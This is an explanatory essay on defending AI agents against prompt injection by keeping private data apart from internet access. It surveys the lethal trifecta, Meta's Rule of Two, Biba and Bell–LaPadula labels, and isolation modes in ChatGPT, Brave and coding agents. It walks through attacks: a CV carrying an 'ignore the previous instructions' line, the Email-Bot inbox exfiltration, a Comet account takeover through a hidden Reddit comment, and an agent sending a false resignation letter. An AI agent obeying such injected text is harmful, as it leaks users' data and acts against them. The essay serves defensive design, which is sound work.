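# Separating AI agents that hold private data from AI agents that use the internet

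## Why private data and internet access are dangerous together in one agent

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task. The model itself only takes in text and produces more text. A tool is ordinary software, such as a web search, a mailbox reader or a command line, and the model uses it by writing a request in a fixed format. A program around the model, which developers call the harness, carries out the request and returns the result as text. The model then writes another request or a final answer. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) settled on almost the same wording in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, after crowdsourcing 211 definitions.

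Suppose a user wants an agent to copy a dental appointment from an email into a calendar. The model first produces a request to search the mailbox for the word "dentist". The harness runs the search and adds the matching emails to the text that the model will read next. The model then produces a request for a calendar entry with the right date. On every pass it reads the whole record so far: the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, its own earlier output and all the tool results. This record is held in the context window, and Anthropic's *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, a guide for developers, describes how the window fills up until it reaches a token limit. The record serves as the agent's short-term memory, as Willison points out, and without it no agent could finish a task of several steps. The drawback is that the dentist's email and the user's request are now part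 of the same text.

### One stream for instructions and data

Programmers learned slowly, through many break-ins, to keep commands and data apart. In an SQL injection, an attack on websites that goes back nearly thirty years, someone types a database command into a form field and the database runs it. A parameterised query prevents this by passing the entry to the database separately, so that the engine can never interpret it as a command. In a prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content an agent reads, to make the agent follow them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection.

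In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that comparing the two attacks is harmful because it leads people to expect a similar fix. A language model predicts each next token from all the text before it, and nothing in that computation separates instructions from data. For example, a recruiter's system might put the instruction to score a CV and the CV itself into one prompt. If a candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore the previous instructions and approve the application, the model may comply.

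The candidate in this example never accesses the recruiter's system. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and Abdelnabi, 2023) introduced the term *indirect* prompt injection for attacks of this kind, in which the attacker plants instructions where an application is likely to retrieve them. The paper demonstrated the attack against Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4.

Model developers wrap each stretch of the context window in role tags, which distinguish the user's words from, say, a tool's output, and they train the model to obey the user but treat tool output only as information. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how these tags affect the internal activations of four models. They put identical passages of web text into each of five kinds of tag and trained a simple classifier to recognise the tag from a model's activations.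 Then they relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. If the tags determined how the models represented the text's role, the classifier's probability for "user" should have dropped to about zero, but it stayed between 76 and 88 percent.

So the wording of a text outweighed its label. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a file, the attack worked 2 percent of the time where the injected command registered least as user text, and 70 percent where it registered most. Ye and colleagues probed models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for the largest models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise advises that delimiters, role labels and written warnings are worth having but are not a hard security boundary.

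### Three capabilities

An attacker gains little by hijacking a model that can only produce text for its own user. Data theft becomes possible when an agent combines three capabilities, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or images an attacker controls that can reach the model), and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. Sending private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration.

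The ways an agent can leak data are easy to overlook. An agent that can load images from the web can leak data without a tool for sending messages. Injected text can make the agent request an image from the attacker's server with the stolen data written into the address, which the server records. A link can leak data the same way if the user clicks it. A single tool often gives an agent both private data and text from strangers. A mailbox, for example, is private, but anyone can write to it. Willison also describes a connector (an add-on that gives an agent access to another service) for the code-hosting site GitHub that combined all three capabilities. It could read public bug reports, which a stranger may have filed, read private code, and publish proposed changes that contained that code.

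Researchers have found such leaks in many products. Willison lists fourteen from April 2023 to February 2025, in products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q, and three more from the weeks before he wrote. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route the data left by. Nobody can do that for a user who builds an agent from several suppliers' connectors, because no single vendor controls the combination. Willison is also skeptical of filters that screen for injected text, because their sellers typically advertise that they catch 95 percent of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. David C adds that an attacker can rephrase an attack in endless ways.

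### The Email-Bot attack

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) works through an attack on an imaginary assistant, Email-Bot, which summarises new mail, looks things up in the inbox and sends replies. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. An attacker sends the user a spam email. Its text includes instructions to gather the private contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker.
2. Email-Bot processes the unread mail, and the harness puts the spam into the context window along with everything else.
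3. The model follows the injected instructions and requests the user's older messages, which the harness duly fetches.
4. The model produces a call to the tool for new emails, with the attacker's address as recipient and the private messages as the body. The harness sends it.

Without untrusted content, the attack fails at step 2, because Email-Bot reads only mail from trustworthy senders, such as close friends, and the spam never enters the context window. Without private data, it fails at step 3. The model still follows the injected instructions, but the agent runs in something like a test environment and has no messages worth stealing. Without free external communication, it fails at step 4. The model may have read the whole inbox for the attacker, but the harness sends mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Meta concludes that an unsupervised agent should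 have at most two of the three properties within a session.

Only the first of these changes prevents the hijack. The other two limit the damage, whether or not the model recognises the attack. David C recommends designing on the assumption that a hijack will happen. In the worst case, the attacker can do anything the agent's tools allow, so ordinary software has to restrict those tools. He cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An Email-Bot reading a stranger's message should be able to do no more than the stranger could. Some harm remains possible even then, since a hijacked agent that cannot send anything can still give its user a false summary.

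Internet access supplies two of the three capabilities at once, because web pages are untrusted content and every request for a page also sends a message to somebody's server. Taking internet access away from an agent that holds private data therefore removes the easiest way for that data to leak and one large source of prompt injections. An agent that reads mail can still encounter injections in spam, so its safety then depends on having no way to send data out.

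### The Comet browser

Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity, has a sidebar assistant that can read the open page and the browsing history and can operate the browser much as a person would. Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to stop one site from stealing from another. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of an attacker's page open in one tab and a bank in another. The browser stops the attacker's page from reading or changing anything in the bank's tab. An assistant that reads one tab and acts in the other with the user's logins bypasses this protection.

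Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025) found that when a user asked the Comet browser to summarize a page, Comet passed part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request. The assistant had the user's full privileges in every logged-in session, potentially including bank accounts, company systems, private email and cloud storage. Chaikin and Sahib worked for Brave, which makes a competing browser.

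The researchers hid instructions in a Reddit comment, behind a spoiler tag. A user opened the page, clicked the button for a summary, and did nothing more. The assistant read the user's email address on their Perplexity account page and used it to start a new login, which made Perplexity send a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, and read the code. It posted the address and the code as a reply to the Reddit comment, where the attacker could use them to take over the account.

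Chaikin and Sahib reported the flaw on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. A retest on 28 July showed that the fix was incomplete. By 13 August the flaw appeared to be fixed, and Brave published its findings on 20 August. Brave later added an update saying that further testing had shown Perplexity still had not fully dealt with this kind of attack.

Brave had a commercial interest in finding a rival's flaws, but the security firm Trail of Bits found similar ones when Perplexity hired it to test Comet before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes how, in April 2025, the auditors built several web pages that each caused the assistant to copy the user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user asked for a summary. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, credits the audit with helping the company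 close these gaps before launch, but Brave found another flaw of the same kind in July. Perplexity had most likely blocked particular attack routes while leaving the dangerous combination of private data and internet access in place.

Later findings fit that reading. In October 2025, Chaikin and Sahib reported in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* that they had got instructions into Comet through image text too faint for the user to see. In March 2026, the security company Zenity described in *PerplexedBrowser* how a calendar invitation led Comet to read files on the user's computer and send them out. Comet displayed safety warnings only after the data had been sent. Perplexity had fixed the flaw before Zenity disclosed it. Perplexity has also built a filter, BrowseSafe, which it says detects 91 percent of injections, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to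 patch the gaping security holes*.

Comet is not the only vulnerable browser. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven browsers with built-in agents in early 2026. They carried out a full cross-site theft on ChatGPT Atlas and found the preconditions for one in Comet, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome. The browsers that gave their agents less access were generally safer. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that in June 2026 the security firm LayerX got all six AI browser tools it tested to leak data, and that most of the vendors had not yet fixed the problem.

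Chaikin and Sahib of Brave proposed several remedies. One was to separate the user's instructions from the page's contents before sending both to the model. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, replied that nobody had yet found a convincing way to make a model respect that separation, and that Brave was building a similar agent. Chaikin and Sahib also want browsers to isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing, so that no one enters the powerful agentic mode by accident. This proposal avoids Willison's objection because it does not rely on the model. They ask why an assistant that summarises Reddit threads should be able to open the user's email. They repeated the advice to isolate agentic browsing in October. It is weaker than fully separating private data from internet access, since an agentic mode that the user enters on purpose could still have access to all the user's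 logins.

### Separate, track or train

Developers can respond to the danger in three ways. They can divide the work between agents so that none has both private data and internet access. They can use information-flow control, which labels the data inside one system, keeps the labels attached through every step, and uses them to determine which actions to block. Or they can train the model to follow its user's instructions and ignore any that appear in web pages and emails.

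The strictest form of separation is a partition in which every agent session runs in one of two modes, and software outside the model enforces the choice. In private-data mode, the agent has private data but no internet access. In internet mode, it has internet access but no private data or logged-in accounts. An agent or session that combines private data with internet access is a mixed setup. How well separation works depends on what still passes between the two sides, because somebody will want to carry results across. People are also more likely to keep to it if it is convenient. Someone who needs a fact from the web to answer a private email has a reason to want a mixed setup, and that need may come up several times a day.

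## How a strict partition works

A strict partition forbids an AI agent with access to private data from also having access to untrusted content or communicating externally. This rules out three of the eight possible combinations of these three properties. The Agents Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025 and modelled partly on a similarly named policy for the Chromium browser, forbids only agents that have all three properties.

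| Private data | Untrusted content | External communication | Example of an agent | Rule of Two | Strict partition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Converts recipe measurements that the user types in | Allows | Allows |
| No | Yes | No | Summarises a saved web page on a computer with no network | Allows | Allows |
| No | No | Yes | Posts a rain gauge's readings to a public website | Allows | Allows |
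| No | Yes | Yes | Searches the web without any logins | Allows | Allows |
| Yes | No | No | Searches the user's own diary offline | Allows | Allows |
| Yes | Yes | No | Summarises an inbox but cannot send anything | Allows | Forbids |
| Yes | No | Yes | Emails invoices from a firm's own accounts and reads no replies | Allows | Forbids |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Reads an inbox and sends replies unsupervised | Forbids | Forbids |

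Meta defines two of the properties more broadly than the table does. Private data also includes access to any sensitive system, and external communication also includes changing anything, such as deleting a file.

The inbox summariser and the invoice sender cannot leak data to a stranger as long as each still lacks its missing capability, but this is hard to ensure. One of Meta's examples is a travel assistant that searches the web and holds the user's private information. To limit what it can send, Meta has the user confirm every booking or payment and lets the assistant visit only addresses from trusted sources, not ones it constructs itself. Another example is a coding agent with access to a company's production systems. A filter removes any text by untrusted authors, and human reviewers restore anything it removed by mistake. If the traveller approves a bad request without reading it,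 or a reviewer restores the wrong file, the agent has all three capabilities again.

Under a strict partition, an attacker can steal data from an agent in private-data mode only if the partition fails both to keep hostile text out and to block every route for sending data out. However, the partition also rules out agents that are probably harmless, such as the invoice sender.

### Enforcement outside the model

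*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the model the way an operating system treats a user who may have fallen for a scam. Ordinary software checks every action the model attempts. In a partition, that software has to control credentials, storage, network access and sessions.

Credentials are the simplest part to separate. The private-data agent gets the credentials for the mailbox and the calendar. The internet agent gets no passwords, cookies or access tokens, and none are stored on a disk it can read. Storage takes more care, because private data collects in places users forget, such as download folders, logs and the files in which many agents keep notes about their user.

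A private-data agent with "no internet" usually still has to reach a few network addresses, because most language models and mailboxes run on a supplier's servers. The firewall allows those addresses and blocks the rest, but data can still leave through an allowed address. Anything that can log in to a mail server can normally send mail to anyone, so the harness also has to withhold the sending function. For this reason, Pirch and colleagues recommend filtering both by network address and by the account or person an agent can contact.

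Finally, the user or the harness chooses the mode when a session opens, and the model has no tool for changing it.

Pirch and colleagues tried 16 kinds of attack on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and on three similar programs. Stealing stored credentials worked only against OpenClaw itself. NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a container and filters its traffic, was the only one to block requests to arbitrary web addresses. But all four sent messages to people outside the conversation, since none restricted whom the agent could contact. The researchers mostly kept the default settings and counted an attack as successful if it worked once in three tries, so the results show which attacks were possible but give little indication of how often they would succeed.

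In the 1970s, military computer scientists called this kind of gatekeeping software a reference monitor. Kenneth Biba's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, requires the monitor to check every access, be tamperproof, and provably enforce its policy. NemoClaw's filter did not check every access, because messages went around it.

### Sessions, agents, accounts and machines

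The easiest way to separate the two modes is by session, where the same agent ends one conversation and starts another with an empty context window. This fails if anything survives from the old session. OpenClaw and its relatives, for example, keep long-term notes in text files and store records of past conversations. In all four programs, Pirch and colleagues got the agent to give one user the contents of another user's sessions. When they switched the model to GPT-5.5, their attack on IronClaw, the most security-focused of the four, did not succeed within their budget, but a partition should hold whichever model is running.

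Using two agents is better because each has its own tools, instructions and memory, and an agent without a web tool cannot browse by accident. But if both run under one account on one computer, an agent with a command line can read the other's files. Pirch and colleagues found a similar weakness between add-ons within a single agent. In every program where the test applied, one add-on could read another's private log.

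Operating systems have long kept users out of each other's files, so running each agent under its own user account keeps it out of the other's files. A firewall can also apply different rules to each account. The two agents still share a computer, though, and any online account that both are logged in to would let data pass between them.

If each agent has its own machine, physical or virtual, the network rules can be kept outside that machine, where the agent cannot change them even if it takes over the whole machine. In their experiments, Pirch and colleagues gave each program a virtual machine and restored it to a clean snapshot before every attack, so that nothing carried over. An internet agent could run the same way every day. For someone with a single laptop, using a disposable virtual machine for internet mode probably gives the most protection for the effort, because attackers reach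 that side first.

### Secrets must not move down, and untrusted data must not move up

A partition must keep private data from reaching the internet and keep text from the internet from reaching the agent that handles private data. Researchers at the MITRE Corporation worked out rules for both in the 1970s.

In *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) set out to describe mathematically what it would take for a military computer never to give information to a program without the right clearance. They wanted an absolute guarantee rather than a probabilistic one. The Bell–LaPadula model, which grew out of this work, gives every program and file a secrecy level. A program can read only files at or below its own level and write only to files at or above it. A program cleared for secret files therefore cannot write to an unclassified one, and information never moves to a lower level.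 Biba notes that this holds even if nobody trusts the program to behave properly, which is the right assumption for an AI model that an attacker may have hijacked.

These rules don't prevent sabotage, since they let an unclassified program overwrite a secret file. Biba gives the example of a database of transport routes. Almost anyone may read it, but logistics programs depend on its being correct in a national emergency. He therefore also gave programs and files an integrity level, which measures how far people can trust them. In the strict version of the Biba model, a program can read only what is at least as trustworthy as itself and write only to what is no more trustworthy than itself. Biba also distinguished direct sabotage, which he compared to a knife attack, from indirect sabotage, which he compared to poisoned food. Prompt injection is indirect sabotage, because the attacker never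 touches the private files but supplies input to the agent that does.

Write S for secrecy level and I for integrity level. Together, the two models give these conditions:

- An agent can read an item only if S(agent) ≥ S(item) and I(agent) ≤ I(item).
- An agent can write to an item only if S(agent) ≤ S(item) and I(agent) ≥ I(item).

A strict partition gives everything on the private side a high level of both secrecy and integrity, and everything on the internet side a low level of both. The secrecy conditions stop the private-data agent from writing to the web and the internet agent from reading private files. The integrity conditions stop the private-data agent from reading the web and the internet agent from writing to private files. Each of these four actions breaks exactly one condition, so enforcing only secrecy or only integrity would leave two of them possible. With secrecy alone,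 text on a web page could cause the private-data agent to delete files or falsify a summary. The agent would read only trusted text if integrity alone were enforced, but it could still post a private file to the web by mistake.

When both sets of conditions apply, nothing can cross between the two sides. Ray (2018), in lecture slides on computer security, warns that this happens when a system uses one label for both secrecy and integrity, and recommends two independent labels. A strict partition blocks all crossings by design. It is easy to check, but every useful exchange between the two sides needs an exception that somebody has allowed.

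Biba also described a more flexible policy, the low-water mark. A program may read untrustworthy data, but its integrity level then drops to the level of that data, and it can no longer change anything more trustworthy. Biba thought the policy behaved badly in practice, because a program could lock itself out of files it needed, and the only remedy was to restart it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the low-water mark to agents, so that a model that has read untrusted data should not be able to authorise important actions.

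### The one-way switch

Meta suggests a similar arrangement for agents that need both the internet and private data. The agent starts with internet access and no private data. When it needs private data, the harness turns off communication and then opens the private files in the same session. This preserves the partition's protection of secrecy, since private data still cannot reach the internet, but not its protection of integrity, since untrusted text from the web is still in the context window when the agent reads the private files.

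Meta leaves out the details of how to do this safely. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) supplies some of them in a computer-checked proof about a related design. In that design, a trusted program fixes the agent's plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a monitor outside the model can take tools away. Dongol compares this agent with an imaginary twin that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys injected instructions. The real agent counts as secure if anything an attacker can learn from it could also be learned from the twin, given some input. The main theorem is that the agent is secure if, when it first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection makes the agent issue a single extra call, and it does not cover what an attacker could learn from timing.

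The order of events matters. Dongol considers an agent that can send messages and has to read a stranger's email and then a secret:

- With a late fence, the agent reads the email, then the secret, and then loses the power to send. The injected instruction can send the secret just before the fence goes up.
- With a middle fence, the agent reads the email, loses the power to send, and then reads the secret. The secret is safe, but the injection can send any private data that was in the agent's memory from the start.
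- With an early fence, the agent loses the power to send before it reads the email, and the injection can send nothing.

Meta's switch lets an agent use the internet in the first phase of a session and private data only in the second. The session must therefore start with nothing private in it, including saved notes about the user and logins. The user's request can also contain private information. For example, someone who types "find a divorce lawyer near Leeds" has put a secret into the internet phase.

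When the agent switches from internet access to private data, the harness has to close every route out. The display that shows the agent's answers must not load images from the web. The harness also has to stop scheduled jobs and queued messages, since they could run later with private data. It has to remove any add-on the agent installed while online, because an attacker may have written it. In three of the four programs that Pirch and colleagues tested, an add-on could download more code and run it immediately.

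The agent must not get its internet access back afterwards. In one of Dongol's test cases, the monitor restores the agent's ability to send while an old email is still in the context window, and the agent leaks data. To go online again, the agent needs a new session that clears everything the model retains from untrusted content, including memory that carries over between conversations. Notes from the private phase must also stay out of later internet sessions.

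Dongol's theorem does not apply to agents in which the model chooses each tool call as it goes, which are the agents most people use. But the simple argument for the switch still holds for them, because the agent gets private data only after it has lost every way to send data out.

### Planning a trip

Suppose a user in Leeds wants an agent's help to plan a weekend with a friend in Lisbon. The user's free dates are in a calendar, the friend's plans are in the mailbox, and the prices are on the web. Under a strict partition, the work goes like this:

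| Step | Mode | What must cross to the other side |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find free weekends in the calendar and the friend's plans in the mailbox | Private-data mode | The route, two possible weekends and a price limit go out |
| 2. Look up flights and hotels | Internet mode | A list of times and prices comes in |
| 3. Check the list against the calendar and the friend's emails, and choose | Private-data mode | The chosen flight and hotel go out |
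| 4. Book and pay | Neither; the user does this in an ordinary browser | The user's name, passport details and card number go out |
| 5. Add the trip to the calendar | Private-data mode | The airline's confirmation email comes in |

The request sent after step 1 contains a few dates and a price, but not the friend's name or the meetings that fill the other weekends. A travel site can still learn from it when the user may be away from home. The request also needs checking, because a hijacked agent could hide other private data in it. The list returned after step 2 should contain only times, prices and names, because a hotel's description of itself could easily contain an injection.

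Step 4 fits neither mode, because it needs private data and a live website at the same time. Meta's travel assistant would make the booking itself and ask for confirmation. Under the partition, the user has to type in the details, and if the fare has gone up, the process returns to step 2.

The one-way switch would make the trip easier to plan. The user enters only the route and the month, and the agent collects prices for every weekend in May. It then goes offline, opens the calendar and the mailbox, and picks the best option. The travel sites never learn which weekends are free, and nobody has to carry a list from one agent to the other. But the agent cannot check a price again without a new session, and a hostile web page could steer it towards a particular hotel or get it to write a false entry in the calendar.

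### The inbox problem

Steps 1 and 5 put the mailbox in private-data mode, although strangers can write to it. An agent that reads an inbox offline combines private data with untrusted content, which a strict partition forbids. Taken literally, the rule would bar agents from using email. Calendars can have the same problem. Dongol does not count a calendar as a trusted source if it accepts invitations from outsiders, and Zenity's attack on Comet began with such an invitation.

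One answer is to treat the inbox as private and prevent any data from leaving. Willison imagines an attacker emailing an assistant instructions to forward its user's password-reset messages to the attacker and then delete them. An offline agent cannot forward the messages, but it can still delete them if it has permission to change the mailbox. It should therefore be able to do little more than read messages and draft replies. Even a draft can leak private data if an injection puts the data there and the user sends it without checking.

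Letting the agent read email only from trustworthy senders, as Meta suggests for Email-Bot, keeps out most spam. But these senders can forward text written by other people, and attackers can take over the senders' accounts.

The harness could also open each new message in a fresh session, with no access to the rest of the mailbox. Dongol's test cases include an agent that reads this way. A hostile email could then expose only its own contents, which the attacker already knows. But the agent could not connect one message with another, for example to compare the friend's plans with the airline's confirmation. An offline inbox with few permissions is probably the most practical choice for most people, though it is weaker than a strict partition.

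### Harm without private data

Deleting the messages caused harm without leaking data, which Willison's lethal trifecta does not cover. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the Rule of Two partly because it covers such harm. On reflection, he objected to Meta's diagram, which marked an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things as "safe" if it had no private data, because such an agent can still do harm.

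Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the rule's private-data property covers every sensitive system, so an agent without that property can only make changes that matter little, for example in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading keeps the rule sound, but it leaves developers to decide which systems are sensitive. An agent that edits a company's public website may hold no secrets, but a hijacker could still use it to publish a false profit warning.

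A strict partition keeps internet mode out of all logged-in accounts, so a hijacked agent cannot edit the website or spend the user's money. The agent can still do anything an anonymous visitor can, such as submitting forms or flooding a site with requests from the user's IP address, and it can save a harmful file that the user opens later. Limiting the number of requests reduces the unwanted traffic, and using a disposable machine means the files are deleted with it. Neither measure prevents false answers, which Meta lists among the problems that the Rule of Two does not solve.

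## Separate modes in current products

By late 2026, OpenAI, Brave, Anthropic and GitHub all offered agents with a mode that withholds the user's private data or restricts the agent's internet access. Each mode provides at most one of the two halves of a strict partition, and most users can leave the mode with a few clicks.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. It is off by default. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), it suits a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and most people do not need it.

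In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only cached copies of web pages, and no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It cannot fetch images from the web or download files. The mode also disables deep research, which reads many websites to write a report, and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates websites by itself. Users cannot let code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, connect to the network. But ChatGPT keeps its memory, and users can still upload files, according to OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* as it stood in early December 2026.

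Suppose a user uploads a contract and asks ChatGPT whether one of its clauses is normal. ChatGPT opens a legal website where an attacker has planted an injection, an instruction to request a page from the attacker's server with the contract price in the address. With live browsing, the request would reach that server, and the attacker could read the price in its logs. In Lockdown Mode, the software looks for the page among the cached copies, finds nothing, and sends the attacker no request. OpenAI calls such restrictions deterministic because they work the same way however persuasive the injection is.

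The injection still reached the model. OpenAI warns that cached pages and uploaded files can contain injections, and that these can make an answer wrong. In the example, ChatGPT might tell the user that an unfair clause is standard. Lockdown Mode therefore lets the model handle private data and untrusted content together, and only blocks the data from leaving. The Rule of Two allows that combination, but a strict partition forbids it.

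Apps, OpenAI's name for ChatGPT's connectors, can let private data out even in Lockdown Mode. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and any app actions that conflict with its protections. In a managed workspace, such as a large company's, administrators choose which apps and actions stay available, so the protection depends on their choices. OpenAI advises them not to enable apps they distrust, or any write action whose results an attacker might see. That rules out posting comments on public bug reports, even through a trusted app. Read actions in trusted apps are safer, but they can still supply secrets that an attacker could send out another way.

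Personal users turn the mode on in their security settings and can turn it off for a single chat from a label in the message box. Turning it off mid-chat restores live browsing while the context window still holds the private files and possibly a prompt injection, so starting a new chat is safer. In managed workspaces, administrators assign the mode through a role, and a workspace owner has to remove a member from that role to lift the restrictions.

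Lockdown Mode does not affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has its own network settings. OpenAI does not guarantee that the mode stops every leak. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had bypassed the mode and that OpenAI had patched the flaw.

### Atlas's logged-out mode

OpenAI's Atlas browser, launched in October 2025, had a logged-out mode that took the opposite approach, letting the agent use the live web but withholding the user's accounts. Unlike in logged-in mode, where the agent could use any site the user was already signed in to, it got none of the existing cookies and could enter an account only with the user's specific approval, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*. OpenAI's description does not mention browser memories, an optional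 feature that told the agent about sites the user had visited, so some private information may still have reached the agent.

Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, recommended logged-out mode for any task that did not involve the user's accounts. He thought logged-in mode best suited to narrow tasks on very trusted sites, such as adding ingredients to a shopping cart. Willison (2025), in *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, praised logged-out mode as a tried and tested pattern, and he often has coding agents use a browser that has none of his logins. He objected to logged-in mode because it leaves a security decision to users who mostly cannot judge the risk. He also tried Watch Mode, which should have paused the agent when he looked away from a sensitive site, but the agent kept running on both GitHub and a banking site.

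Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) repeated the advice to use logged-out mode. The company had trained a model to invent injections and test them against the Atlas agent. In one successful attack, the model put a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI retrained the agent against attacks of this kind but wrote that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. Without access to the mailbox, a logged-out agent could not have sent the letter, but it also could not have written the out-of-office reply.

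*OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Atlas would close on 9 August and that a new ChatGPT desktop app would take over its agentic browsing. According to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*, the app's browser does not use the user's Chrome profile, so the agent starts without the logins stored there. By default, the agent asks before it uses a new website. But users can sign in to sites, and 9to5Mac reports that the browser has a password manager and keeps its state between sessions. The browser therefore starts close to internet mode and becomes a mixed setup once the user signs in to a mailbox.

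ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a remote computer and also keeps its own cookies and logins. For tasks that need existing logins, OpenAI recommends its Chrome extension, which lets ChatGPT work in the user's everyday browser. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains that users of the desktop app choose between the built-in browser and Chrome by typing "@" in a chat. Choosing Chrome by mistake gives the agent access to every account the user is signed in to there.

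### Brave's separate profile

Brave offers no such choice and runs AI browsing only in a separate profile, a copy of the browser with its own cookies, logins, cache and site data. Its employees Chaikin and Sahib had urged browser makers to isolate agentic browsing. The browser enforces the separation, so a hijacked agent cannot reach a bank account open in the user's regular profile. The agent also cannot access the browser's settings, unencrypted pages or sites listed as dangerous.

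By May 2026, Brave offered AI browsing for early testing in every release channel, but only to people who switched it on in a page of experimental settings. The user also has to start each session by hand. AI browsing has its own profile, with a different colour scheme and layout so that users don't mistake it for the ordinary one. To leave, the user clicks an icon and picks another profile.

As with ChatGPT's built-in browser, the separation can weaken over time. Brave keeps the AI profile and its data after the window closes, so if a user signs in to a shop there, the agent may still be signed in a week later. Users can clear the data or delete the profile. Some private data also enters the profile without any login if the user lets the agent draw on the memory of Brave's ordinary assistant, which holds preferences and past research.

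Brave decided not to ask permission for each new site because, in its experience developing browsers, frequent prompts with little context train people to ignore warnings. It prefers to interrupt the user only when a second AI model flags the agent's next action as a possible mismatch with the user's request. This checker receives the request and the agent's response but not the web page, which makes it harder for the page's author to influence. Brave concedes that a hijacked agent could still produce output designed to get past the checker, and says it may reconsider prompts for each site after hearing from users and researchers.

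Brave can show fewer prompts because the agent uses a separate profile. If the agent visits a hostile page and the checker misses the attack, the attacker still gets only what is in the AI profile, a limit that doesn't exist when an agent runs in the user's everyday browser.

### Network access in coding agents

A coding agent usually works on private source code, and on a developer's own computer it may also be able to read passwords and access keys. It sometimes needs the internet, mostly to download packages, the ready-made libraries that programs depend on. OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub each sell an agent that can run on the user's computer or in the cloud, and their default settings differ considerably.

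OpenAI's Codex has no network access by default when it runs on the user's computer. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that the operating system runs the agent's commands in a sandbox, which blocks network connections and prevents changes outside the project folder. Codex asks for approval when a command needs the network. Its web search uses cached results, as Lockdown Mode does, and OpenAI tells users to treat those as untrusted too. A user can permanently allow network access with one line in a settings file. Starting Codex with an option nicknamed "yolo" removes the sandbox and the approval prompts and makes web search live.

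In the cloud, Codex works in two phases. First, a setup script with full internet access downloads packages and can use any secrets the developer has stored. Then the system removes the secrets, cuts the connection and starts the agent. This resembles Meta's one-way switch, except that no model is running during the online phase, so an injection has no model to hijack. A downloaded package can still contain hostile text that the agent reads later, while offline.

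Developers can turn on internet access for the agent phase in each cloud environment, for every site or for a list of approved domains. They can also block the types of request that normally upload data. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* illustrates the risk with a bug report that asks the agent to run a short command, which posts the developer's most recent change to a stranger's server.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also has a sandbox for use on the user's computer, but it is off by default. On Windows, the sandbox needs a Linux subsystem. With the sandbox on, the agent's shell commands cannot reach any domain until the user approves it or, in some modes, a classifier model does. The operating system blocks every other route. The commands can still read nearly all of the computer's files, including stored passwords, unless the user restricts this.

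Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Its web search and page-fetching tools follow separate permission rules, and connectors on the user's computer run with the user's full access. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside, normally after the user or a classifier approves. A company can close several of these gaps by disabling the retry, locking the list of domains and preventing Claude Code from starting without its sandbox.

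Claude Code's cloud sessions are more restricted by default. Each session gets a new virtual machine with a copy of the developer's code. According to Anthropic's *Cloud environments*, network access in a new environment is set to "Limited", which permits package sites and other approved domains. The user can change this setting in a menu, and the change applies to running sessions within about a minute, so an agent can gain wider access in the middle of a task.

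Anthropic also keeps some credentials away from the agent. A developer can store a key for an outside service, and a proxy adds it to requests only after they leave the virtual machine. A hijacked agent could not read or leak the key, but it could still make requests that the service would accept as the developer's.

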